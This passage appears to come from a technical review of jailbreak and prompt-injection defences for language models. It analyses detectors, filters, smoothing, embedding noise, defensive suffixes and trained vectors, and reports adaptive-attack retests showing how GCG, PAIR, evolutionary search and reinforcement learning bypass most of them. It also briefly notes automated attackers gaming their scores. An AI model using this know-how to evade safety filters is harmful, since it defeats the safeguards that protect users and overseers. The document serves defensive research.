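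This would be systematic masking, which checking the real loss can't correct. But this is still a guess, because the normalisation step could change the sign of the relationship. The BERT-like value model also recovered only 2.9% of the missing tokens in a separate test, so the training may not have shaped its gradients as intended. A search that proposes random tokens and checks their real loss would show whether the gibberish that works on the other models also exists for this one, but the main results on the language models include only GCG.

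Even a favourable result would not show whether the defence works against jailbreaks, because the models had no refusals to overcome and the target texts were harmless stories. The search was also much smaller than on a chat model, with only 2,048 tokens to choose from.

### Luring the search to a decoy

A defender could also plant decoy phrases for a gradient search to find. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) used this method to defend text classifiers against universal triggers. In one example, the defender adds the words "queen gambit" to negative reviews and trains the classifier to label them positive. A program searching for words that turn reviews positive will tend to find the planted phrase, which a second network recognises.

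Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, brought the idea to chat models and jailbreaks. They choose a set of trap tokens and fine-tune the model on pairs of random suffixes, one with trap tokens and one without. Let a be the model's loss on the harmful answer after the suffix with traps, and b the loss after the other one. Two terms of the training objective are, apart from a constant,

$$\max(0,\ a-b+\gamma)\quad\text{and}\quad -a$$

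The first keeps a below b by a margin γ, which steers a search towards the traps. The second raises a, so a search that ends at a trap still doesn't get a harmful answer. Further training makes successful suffixes carry recognisable traces of the traps. Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01% and say they could trace 87.9% of attacks.

This jailbreak experiment deliberately reshapes the loss an attacker searches over, but its objective doesn't include the gradient's alignment with embeddings. The decoys may not be the main reason it works. Raising a and b together leaves the first term unchanged and improves the second, whatever weights the developer gives the two terms. Training therefore pushes the model to make harmful answers unlikely after *all* the random suffixes, which is close to ordinary safety training with gibberish added. Training the same model on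 random suffixes without decoys would show how much the decoys contribute.

Du and colleagues also say that the defence holds when attackers know which tokens are traps. Such attackers can leave those tokens out of the search, so if the result is right, something besides the traps must be protecting the model. The attack success rate, below 0.01%, is hard to take literally, since it means fewer than one success in 10,000 attempts.

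### Detectors that read gradients

GradSafe and Gradient Cuff are detectors that use gradients without changing the model or the prompt. Token Highlighter, by contrast, uses gradients to choose tokens in the prompt, which it then weakens.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its input. It pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes how training on that pair would change the weights. For an unsafe prompt, the change would have to undo some of the model's safety training, so different unsafe prompts should produce similar changes.

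To set up GradSafe, Xie and colleagues compare the gradients of two unsafe and two safe prompts along every row and column of Llama-2's weight matrices, about 2.5 million slices. They keep the slices where the unsafe prompts' gradients are much more similar to each other than to the safe prompts' gradients. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradients and those of the unsafe prompts on these slices, and GradSafe flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25.

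XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound alarming. GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts. Xie and colleagues don't state a false-alarm rate, but their figures imply that GradSafe wrongly flagged about 32 of the safe prompts, or 13%. When they asked Llama-2 whether each prompt was safe, it caught 99% of the unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged about three quarters of the safe ones. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, GradSafe caught 67% of the toxic prompts, and a quarter of the prompts it flagged were not toxic.

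The safety-training explanation also fits the result of a further test. On a version of Llama-2 without this training, GradSafe's area under the precision-recall curve on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574, where guessing would give about 0.44. But neither collection was built to test optimised suffixes. A successful suffix already makes the model likely to begin with "Sure", which leaves less safety training to undo and could weaken GradSafe's signal on the attacks that succeed.

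Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, do use an input gradient, though of a different loss from the attacker's. Their refusal loss is the probability that the model does *not* refuse a prompt. The detector estimates it by sampling ten answers and looking for refusal phrases, and blocks the prompt at once if more than half are refusals. Otherwise it adds the same small random shift to all the prompt's embeddings, samples ten more answers, and repeats this for ten different shifts. The estimated gradient is

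$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{f(E+\mu u_i)-f(E)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

where f is the estimated refusal loss, E the prompt's embeddings, u_i a random direction and μ = 0.02. If the length of ĝ exceeds a threshold, the detector blocks the prompt. Hu and colleagues set the threshold on harmless prompts so that the whole procedure rejects at most 5% of them.

The test covered 100 harmful requests under six kinds of jailbreak and 100 harmless prompts. The detector caught 88.3% of the jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B and 74.3% on Vicuna-7B, with false-alarm rates of 2.2% and 3.4%. Without the gradient step, it caught only 69.8% and 29.6%. Checking a prompt can require up to 110 sampled answers, but running them in parallel greatly shortens the delay.

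The gradient step may partly be detecting prompts that the model sometimes refuses, whether or not their gradients are large. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and the shifts don't change that rate. Two estimates from ten answers each will typically differ by about 0.2 by chance, and dividing by 0.02 turns that into an apparent slope of 10. A prompt that the model never refuses gets a slope of zero. Hu and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule this out, because the version without the gradient step blocks a prompt only when most of the answers are refusals. A fairer baseline would count refusals across all 110 samples and use a lower cut-off that gives the same false-alarm rate as the full detector.

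In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed a new detector and retested GradSafe and Gradient Cuff. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, GradSafe caught 71% of GCG attacks and Gradient Cuff caught 90%. On harmless prompts with alarming words, their false-alarm rates rose to 9% and 12%. Adding such prompts to the examples of harmless text lowered both rates to 8%, but also lowered each detector's detection rate by four or five percentage points.

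GradSafe did much worse against GCG attacks that were also designed to avoid detection, catching 12% of them on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attack both jailbroke the model and escaped detection 50% of the time on Llama-2 and 81% on Vicuna. They multiply the jailbreak rate by the evasion rate, which assumes that GradSafe misses successful and failed attacks equally often. They have a rival detector to promote, but a slightly different threshold can't explain a fall from 71% to 12%.

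They didn't run a detector-aware attack on Gradient Cuff, so the only such results here are Hu and colleagues' own. An adapted GCG barely changed the detection rate, which went from 98.8% to 98.6% on Llama-2 and from 89.2% to 88.0% on Vicuna. An adapted PAIR cut it from 69.4% to 35.6% on Vicuna. Unlike PAIR, GCG needs a differentiable loss, and Gradient Cuff's score depends on sampled answers and a phrase list, so the GCG result may partly reflect how hard it is to attack this detector with a gradient search.

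## Experiments that alter the prompt's tokens or embeddings at run time

GradSafe and Gradient Cuff need extra computation to detect a GCG suffix, although a person can usually see at a glance that it is gibberish. A simpler filter measures how unusual a prompt's text is and rejects the most unusual prompts. An operator can also alter every prompt instead of rejecting some, by rewriting its text, perturbing its embeddings or adding tokens. These methods don't change the model's weights.

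### Filtering and rewriting the text

The usual measure of strangeness is perplexity. For a prompt of n tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Soon after the GCG attack appeared, Jain and colleagues considered a perplexity filter, paraphrasing and retokenisation in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Perplexity is low when a language model can predict each token from the ones before it, and very high for gibberish.

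In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found a filter threshold that caught every ordinary GCG prompt in their collection and rejected less than 1% of harmless prompts. The filter didn't work against PAIR because PAIR's rewritten requests are fluent. A threshold low enough to catch most PAIR prompts also rejected at least as many harmless ones.

An attacker can also make the search prefer more predictable tokens. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) tested such a version of GCG on Vicuna-13B in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*. The filter had cut ordinary GCG's success rate from 58% to 1%, and the adapted attack raised it to only 14%.

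Paraphrasing replaces nearly all of a prompt's tokens and tries to keep its meaning. In the same tests, having a language model rephrase each prompt cut GCG's success on Vicuna to 4%, PAIR's from 82% to 25% and hand-written jailbreaks' from 79% to 15%. It did less for GPT-4, where PAIR's success fell only from 50% to 35%. The main drawback is that rephrasing may change the meaning of ordinary requests. Ji and colleagues combined several such rewrites with a vote in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) and claimed the best balance of robustness and usefulness among the defences they compared. A later comparison by the Token Highlighter team found that semantic smoothing blocked attacks well but made the model much less useful.

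Retokenisation changes how the tokenizer splits the text without changing the text itself. Many tokenizers start from single characters and repeatedly merge frequent pairs into longer tokens. Jain and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which skips a random share of these merges. The word "happiness" might then reach the model as "hap", "pi" and "ness" instead of as one token. They reasoned that a GCG suffix probably depends on an exact combination of tokens, which the new split destroys.

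Safety training mostly uses text in its standard tokenisation, so retokenising a prompt might weaken the model's refusals as well as the attack. Tests of retokenisation therefore have to include harmful requests with no adversarial suffix, because disrupting a suffix doesn't help if the model also stops refusing.

An operator could also forbid rare tokens, or tokens that the model hardly saw in training. This would remove some odd behaviour but hardly shrink the attacker's search. Halving a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would still leave about 10⁸⁴ possible 20-token suffixes. GCG nearly always succeeded on Gabrielli and colleagues' baseline story model, which had only 2,048 tokens but also no refusals to overcome. Limiting the vocabulary might still help if working suffixes happen to rely on the forbidden tokens. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran the nearest test in *SmoothLLM*, where they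 tried deleting every word that isn't in a dictionary. This filter did significantly worse against PAIR than their own method, as one would expect, since PAIR writes in ordinary words. It would also delete names, computer code and most foreign text.

### Random edits and a vote

SmoothLLM, Robey and colleagues' method, makes N copies of the prompt and changes a random q% of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge program classifies each answer as harmful or safe. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers; otherwise it returns one of the safe ones.

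The edits can be small, because changing one character usually changes the token that contains it and sometimes its neighbours. If tokens are five characters long on average, changing 10% of the characters alters about 41% of the tokens (1 − 0.9⁵). A GCG suffix rarely works after that many changes, but a person or a good model can still understand a misspelled request.

Let α be the probability that the edits to one copy break the attack. The copies are independent, so the probability that the vote comes out safe is

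$$P(\text{safe})=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

The vote pushes α towards whichever extreme is nearer:

| Chance that one copy breaks the attack | Safe vote, 3 copies | Safe vote, 11 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% |

With α at 60%, three copies give a safe result if all three break the attack (0.6³ = 21.6%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%), which adds up to 64.8%. At 40%, the same sum gives 35.2%, so the operator would have done better to answer a single edited copy. Extra copies only make this worse. (With an even number of copies, SmoothLLM counts a tie as safe, which moves the break-even point a little below 50%.)

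This explains much of SmoothLLM's results. With more than six copies of the prompt, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama-2. PAIR's requests persuade through their meaning, which light misspelling leaves intact, and its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 only halved. In Hase and colleagues' tests on Vicuna-13B, PAIR's success rate fell from 84.1% to 65.8%.

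### What the guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues also prove a formula for how often SmoothLLM will stop a suffix attack. They assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. One can then calculate α from how often random edits change at least k of those characters, and put it into the voting formula.

Taken literally, the assumption is almost never true. If a request has two very different working suffixes of the same length, each is an edited version of the other, and the edits haven't broken the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, also found that success fades gradually as the number of edits grows. For GCG suffixes on Llama-2 with k scattered edits, they fitted the curve

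$$\text{success rate}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

which falls below 5% at six edits but never reaches zero. When the edits replaced one continuous block of characters, the curve levelled off at 4.3%.

They therefore allow a small failure rate ε, so that a suffix with at least k changes may still work with probability up to ε. In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM randomly changes 24 in each copy. In about 98% of copies, at least six of those changes fall in the suffix. With ε at 5%, each copy is safe at least 93% of the time, and a vote over ten copies is safe more than 99.99% of the time.

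The last step requires an ε that holds for the particular suffix used in the attack, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from an average over many suffixes. Suppose edits break the attack 70% of the time on average. If every suffix has the same 70% chance of breaking, a vote over 11 copies raises the safe rate to 92%. If instead 70% of suffixes always break and the other 30% never do, the vote leaves the safe rate at 70%. The part of the fitted curve that never disappears may come from a few suffixes that edits never break, although errors by the judge could also produce it. An attacker who tries many suffixes and keeps the ones that survive editing would make the average even less relevant.

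### What SmoothLLM costs

Even two copies helped a lot, because the attack then had to work on both. With 10% of characters changed, GCG's success rate fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama-2. The Vicuna figure is oddly high, given that when Robey and colleagues changed 10% of the suffix alone, the attack succeeded on a single copy less than 1% of the time with some kinds of edit. The judge may explain part of the gap. Models often replied to a heavily edited request by saying it consisted of unrelated words, and Robey and colleagues note that several common judges count such a reply as a jailbreak. Judging errors are also a practical problem for SmoothLLM, which relies on a judge to decide the vote.

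With ten copies of a prompt, the model must generate ten full answers to every request. Robey and colleagues compare this favourably with GCG, which by their count queries the model about 256,000 times to produce one suffix. They put the defender's advantage at five to six orders of magnitude, but their own figures give about four with ten or twenty copies. The comparison is also unfair because an attacker generates a suffix once, while the operator has to run all the copies for every message from every user.

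The edits also make the model less useful. Changing 5% of characters lowered Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 77.4% to 71.9%. Hase and colleagues found that changing 10% lowered Vicuna-13B's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary instructions, from 61.5% to 27.8%.

Robey and colleagues propose a variant that avoids this loss. It treats the prompt as safe if at least one edited copy gets a safe answer, and then returns the model's answer to the original prompt. They report that this is about as robust as the standard version, but it can't be if it works as described. When the edits break an attack, the variant judges the prompt safe and returns the model's answer to the intact attack. The experiment presumably used a different rule.

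### Noise in the embeddings

Character edits disturb a prompt crudely, because a single wrong letter can turn a common word into three rare tokens. RESTA, proposed by Hase and colleagues, adds random noise to the embeddings instead. It makes ten noisy copies of the user's part of the prompt, and the model predicts the first token of the answer from each copy. RESTA outputs the most common prediction, appends it to all ten copies, and repeats the process for the next token. After 20 tokens, the model continues from the original embeddings plus the 20 chosen tokens. The method is based on the idea that a model that has begun to refuse will usually continue refusing.

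Voting on tokens removes the need for a judge, but unlike voting on whole answers, it can choose compliance when most copies would refuse. This can happen because refusals begin in several ways, while compliant answers often begin with "Sure". If four of ten copies propose "Sure", three propose "I" and three propose "Sorry", then "Sure" wins and all ten must continue from it, even though six were about to refuse.

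Hase and colleagues tried several kinds of noise. The simplest adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Another, "hard directional" noise, changes only the length of the embedding:

$$\tilde e = e + z\,\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert},\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

They hoped this would preserve meaning better, on the theory that an embedding's direction carries most of the meaning. This method gave the best balance against PAIR. The table shows one setting of it on Vicuna-13B. IFEval measures how often a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit.

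| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA beat SmoothLLM on every measure but still cut the model's IFEval score by two fifths. Weaker noise (σ = 0.4) reduced performance less, giving a win rate of 60.5% and an IFEval score of 44.4%, but PAIR attacks succeeded half the time.

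A control experiment supports RESTA's use of embedding noise and shows that voting alone doesn't explain its results. With the same voting but character edits instead of noise, GCG succeeded 44% of the time and the win rate was 47.5%. With embedding noise, GCG succeeded 9% of the time and the win rate was 57.7%.

It is less clear that the noise works by preserving direction. If z is below −‖e‖, the noise reverses the embedding. With σ = 1, this happens to an embedding of length 1 about 16% of the time. Changes in length alone may matter less than they seem to, because Llama-type models such as Vicuna rescale each token's vector to a standard length before the first attention step. A few reversed tokens could therefore cause much of the damage to the suffix. Repeating the experiment with noise that never reverses an embedding would show whether they do.

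The choice of settings also makes RESTA look a little better than it is. Its main results use directional noise against GCG and PAIR but two other kinds of noise against random search, an attack that tries random changes to a suffix. An operator has to pick one setting before knowing which attack will come. RESTA cut random search's success rate on Vicuna from 96% to 44%. All the attack prompts came from a public collection made for undefended models, so the test measures whether noise breaks existing strings, but not whether a new search could find strings that withstand it. The judge saw only the reply, not the request.

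Hase and colleagues give no timings, but RESTA should need a moderate amount of compute. For an answer of 150 tokens, it generates 10 × 20 + 130 = 330 tokens, while SmoothLLM with ten copies generates 1,500 if each answer is the same length. RESTA also has to process the prompt eleven times, which would take up most of the compute when the prompt is a long document and the answer is short.

### Shrinking the most influential tokens

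Noise disturbs every token of the prompt alike. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, try to disturb only the tokens that matter to the attack. Their method asks how likely the model is to begin its reply with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The loss is the negative log-probability of that sentence y:

$$L(E)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid E)$$

Token Highlighter computes the gradient of this loss at each token's embedding and ranks the tokens by the gradient's length. It multiplies the embeddings of the top quarter by a factor β (0.3 for Vicuna-7B and 0.5 for Llama-2-7B), and the model then answers the altered prompt. Setting β to 0 would replace these embeddings with zeros. The team chose partial shrinking because deleting tokens harms ordinary requests.

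Token Highlighter cut the average success rate of six attacks on Vicuna, including GCG and PAIR, from 73.0% to 14.2%. Gradient Cuff, an earlier detector from the same team, lowered it to 24.3%. On Llama-2, every defence in the comparison brought the rate close to zero, so those results don't show which works best. Token Highlighter needs only one extra forward and backward pass per prompt, far less computation than SmoothLLM or Gradient Cuff, which generate repeated answers.

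The team also shrank randomly chosen tokens as a control. This left the model about as useful as before but protected it less, so the ranking contributes to the defense. In the GCG example they show, all the highlighted tokens lie in the suffix. In harmless prompts, the method picks out punctuation marks and words like "How" and "Please", whose loss rarely changes what the user is asking.

The ranking doesn't quite match what the method does with it, however. Shrinking an embedding moves it by −(1 − β)e, so the gradient g predicts a change in the loss of

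$$\Delta L\approx-(1-\beta)\,g\cdot e$$

A defender wants −g·e to be positive, where g is the gradient at a token and e is the token's embedding, because shrinking the embedding should then make the model less likely to agree. Ranking tokens by the length of g does not account for this sign. A token with a large gradient at right angles to its embedding ranks high although shrinking it should have little effect, and shrinking some tokens should even make the model more willing. Ranking by −g·e would use the same gradient, without further gradient computation. This linear prediction may be poor for such a large step, as it is for token swaps, so the two rankings are worth comparing.

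The effect on usefulness depends strongly on β. Hu and colleagues combined Token Highlighter with Self Reminder, a system prompt that tells the model to behave responsibly, and measured how often the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model:

| β | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinking | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
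| 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

At 0.3, the value they recommend for Vicuna, the combination stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered the win rate by 15 points. Attack success fell steeply, from 24.8% to 2.3%, between two neighbouring settings, and an operator would want to know whether the drop occurs between the same settings for other attacks.

The team ran GCG and TAP (a relative of PAIR) with knowledge of the defence. On Vicuna, GCG gained about ten percentage points and TAP gained four. Neither gained more than two on Llama-2.

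### Adding a defensive suffix

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) turns GCG's method around. Zhou and colleagues search for 20 tokens that make a model refuse, and the operator adds them after every user's message. The search uses a linear token score, as GCG does, but computes it from the loss on a safe answer. In simplified form, the aim is

$$\min_{p}\ L_{\text{safe}}\big(x^*(p),p\big),\qquad x^*(p)=\arg\min_{x\in\mathcal A}L_{\text{adv}}(x,p)$$

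where p is the defensive suffix, 𝒜 the set of attacked versions of a request, L_adv the attacker's loss and L_safe the loss on a refusal. The defender improves the suffix for a number of steps, then generates new attacks with the suffix in place, picks the most damaging kind and continues. Zhou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests, three kinds of attack (GCG, PAIR and hand-written jailbreaks) and a single model, Llama-2-7B.

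The suffix also worked on other models. On JailbreakBench, it reduced GCG's success rate to zero on all six models tested. Without the suffix, the rate had been 58% on Vicuna and 34% on GPT-3.5, but only 2% on Llama-2 and 1% on GPT-4. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 16% on Vicuna and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4. Hand-written jailbreaks still succeeded on 70% of requests to Vicuna, down from 79%, although RPO's training had included them.

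The results on a second benchmark, HarmBench, are much weaker. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to new attacks and new types of request, but PAIR was one of the attacks used in training, so the difference in this case must come from the requests or from how each benchmark produces and judges its attacks. Across six attacks, the average success rate on GPT-4 fell from 19.2% to 15.7%, and nearly two thirds of that drop came from GCG. The average on Vicuna fell more, from 48.0% to 29.6%.

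They claim more than this in a theorem that gives a lower limit on the benefit against an unknown attack. The limit includes the term +np, where n is the number of training requests and p is the probability that the unknown attack is stronger than the one used in training. The plus sign means that the guaranteed benefit grows as attacks get stronger, which contradicts their reading of the theorem. With 25 requests and p = 0.1, the term is 2.5, though no defence can reduce a success rate by more than 1. The evidence for the defence therefore has to come from the experiments alone.

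RPO adds a suffix of only 20 tokens to each message. It lowered scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point conversation test, by 0.6 for Vicuna, 0.5 for GPT-3.5 and 0.1 for both Llama-2 and GPT-4. Some answers to short questions mentioned the strange suffix, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding it only to longer messages, though that would give attackers a reason to keep their messages short.

They also ran GCG and PAIR with the suffix in place. GCG succeeded on 1% of requests to Vicuna and PAIR on 20%. Xu and colleagues' later attack got past RPO on most requests, which suggests that this search was too weak.

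### Adding trained vectors

RPO has to choose its 20 tokens from the vocabulary. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, drop that restriction and train the vectors directly. They place five new vectors t before the whole input x and adjust only those vectors to minimise

$$L(t)=-\log p_{\theta}(y\mid[t;x])$$

The vectors have 4,096 coordinates each, so the defence trains about 20,000 numbers, while the model has billions of weights. Because the defence is against prompt injection, half the training examples contain an instruction hidden in the data. The target y is the answer to the user's real instruction. The undefended model writes these answers, which keeps the defended model's style close to the original.

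The company that trains a model would publish the five vectors with it. An operator can add them when the model handles untrusted documents and leave them out otherwise. Without them, the model behaves exactly as before.

Chen and colleagues tested injections that tell the model to print "Hacked". Some were written by hand, and others used a suffix that GCG optimised with full access to the five vectors. The last column gives the result of fine-tuning all the model's weights with the same loss and training data.

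| Model | Written, undefended | Written, defended | Optimised, undefended | Optimised, defended | Optimised, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.4% | 0.5% | 94.7% | 37.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2% | 0.5% | 96.2% | 24.6% | 17.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 84.6% | 4.8% | 94.2% | 59.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% | 73.6% | 46.2% |
| Average | 74.6% | 1.7% | 95.2% | 48.8% | 28.8% |

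The vectors stop almost all written injections, but they fail about half the time against an attack optimised against them, and nearly three quarters of the time on Qwen. The results on written injections gave no sign that Qwen was so much easier to break than Llama-3.1. Defensive instructions in plain words did even worse. When the prompt included a reminder to ignore commands in the data, the optimised attack succeeded 98% of the time.

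The vectors did almost no harm to ordinary answers. The average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 29.7%, practically the same as without them. However, their position mattered a great deal. In a test on Llama-3.1, placing five vectors at the end of the input blocked every written injection but cut the win rate from 29.1% to 5.1%.

The trained vectors are also far larger than real embeddings. The absolute values of their coordinates add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for the tokens in Llama-3.1's vocabulary. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that no real tokens could do the same job. But most of the size comes from the random vectors that training starts with, which already measure about 3,270. When training started from the embedding of a space instead, one vector worked less well (attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, against 0.5% with a random start). Twenty vectors stopped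 every written injection but made the model somewhat less useful. Large vectors may therefore be easier to train without being necessary.

Chen and colleagues say that their vectors don't protect against jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user. A developer could train similar vectors to produce refusals, as RPO does with real tokens, but would have to test them against an adversarial search run with the vectors in place.

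## Tests by attackers who adapt to the defence

### What a fixed list of attacks misses

The easiest way to test a defence is to count how many strings that broke undefended models still work, but this can overstate the protection. GCG strings depend on exact tokens, so almost any change to the model or the prompt stops some of them from working, even if it makes the model no safer. The test also doesn't cover strings that nobody has looked for yet. For example, Chen and colleagues' trained vectors stopped nearly all handwritten injections but failed about half the time once GCG ran with the vectors in place.

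Running a published attack on the defended model is a better test, because the search can then find new strings. Fu and Wang ran six such attacks on ER-CAT, but nobody adapted them to the defence.

Research on image classifiers shows how much adapting the attack can matter. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* was a defence whose developers cited its interpretable gradients as evidence of robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a standard set of attacks succeeded at most 52% of the time on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. The gradients did follow meaning closely, but the classifier was barely robust. A developer who trained a language model to have such gradients would therefore still need to test it with attacks.

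An attack's success also depends on the attacker's resources. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), the same method broke Llama-3-8B on 64% of requests when a weak model wrote the prompts and on 88% when a stronger one did. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker from scratch against each defended model. The attacker learns on 15 requests and is then tested on 85 others, which shows whether it has found a general way past the defence.

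An adaptive test should also include a search that doesn't use gradients, in case the defence only masks them.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of attack:

- GCG, the only one that follows gradients.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks using the defended system's replies and a score.
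- An evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts.
- A contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 human participants.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work and did not try to limit computation. They gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of the paper that described the defence. They checked the attacks scored as successful by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to raise their score without succeeding.

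Seven of the defences protect an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending emails, from instructions hidden in the data it reads. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special tokens, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are separate filters. MELON runs the agent a second time on a different task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The table compares a fixed attack with the evolutionary search, first on Gemini 2.5 Pro and then on GPT-5 Mini. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

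| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
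| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show most clearly that fixed attacks can overstate a model's robustness. Without any defence, the model resisted the fixed attack every time but the search attack only a quarter of the time.

Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences. That figure exaggerates the contrast with adaptive attacks, because it comes from using Spotlighting on a model already specially trained to resist injections. The fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting did almost nothing even against the fixed attack.

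They also conclude that prompt-based defences make a model no more robust, which doesn't fit the results for GPT-5 Mini. On that model, spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47% over 80 test cases, a drop too large to attribute easily to chance. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well. The defences did little to slow the attacker on Gemini, where the search typically needed 13 queries to find its first successful attack without a defence and 14 to 46 with one.

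People did better still. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the contestants, since there were often hundreds of them and the search had one run per scenario. But the best single contestant to attempt all 29 also beat the search, succeeding in 75%.

The other five defences include those closest to the three proposals. One of these, RPO, adds an optimised defensive suffix, and it did very badly. On HarmBench, Zhou and colleagues had reported that six attacks had average success rates of 15.7% on GPT-4 and 29.6% on Vicuna. On the same benchmark, Nasr and colleagues reached 98% with reinforcement learning and 96% with GCG. Zhou and colleagues had also run GCG with the suffix in place, and it succeeded on only 1% of requests to Vicuna. Knowledge of the defence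 therefore can't explain the whole difference. Much of it may come from the search budget, target model or judge.

Reinforcement learning defeated circuit breakers, which retrain a model's internal vectors, on every HarmBench request. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in data. Reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed attack, but the evolutionary search reached 96%. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading suspicious text. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but reinforcement learning bypassed it in every case.

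In most of the attacks on the trained models, the attacker's text imitated instructions from the system. ASIDE is supposed to help against this by using separate embeddings for instructions and data, so the imitation would still get data embeddings. Nasr and colleagues didn't test ASIDE, so it's still unknown whether a model with ASIDE would ignore the imitation.

Their results provide little evidence about gradient-embedding alignment. They used GCG only against RPO, which changes neither the model's embeddings nor its weights. They consider today's gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly. They broke the other 11 defences without using gradients, so making the gradients harder to follow wouldn't have stopped those attacks.

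### Adversarially trained models and circuit breakers

Nasr and colleagues say the trained defences failed because their training relied on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. They make an exception for defences that search for the worst perturbation during training, but only against the kind of perturbation searched. CAT does this, but it searches over small shifts in embeddings, not rewritten requests.

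In *MixAT*, Dékány and colleagues retested CAT and several other defences on 40 HarmBench requests. They tried each request without an attack and with six attacks, including GCG and PAIR. Because different attacks succeed on different requests, they counted the requests that got a harmful answer at least once. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that each model answered.

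| Model | Defence | GCG | PAIR | At least one success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| | CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| | MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 98% |
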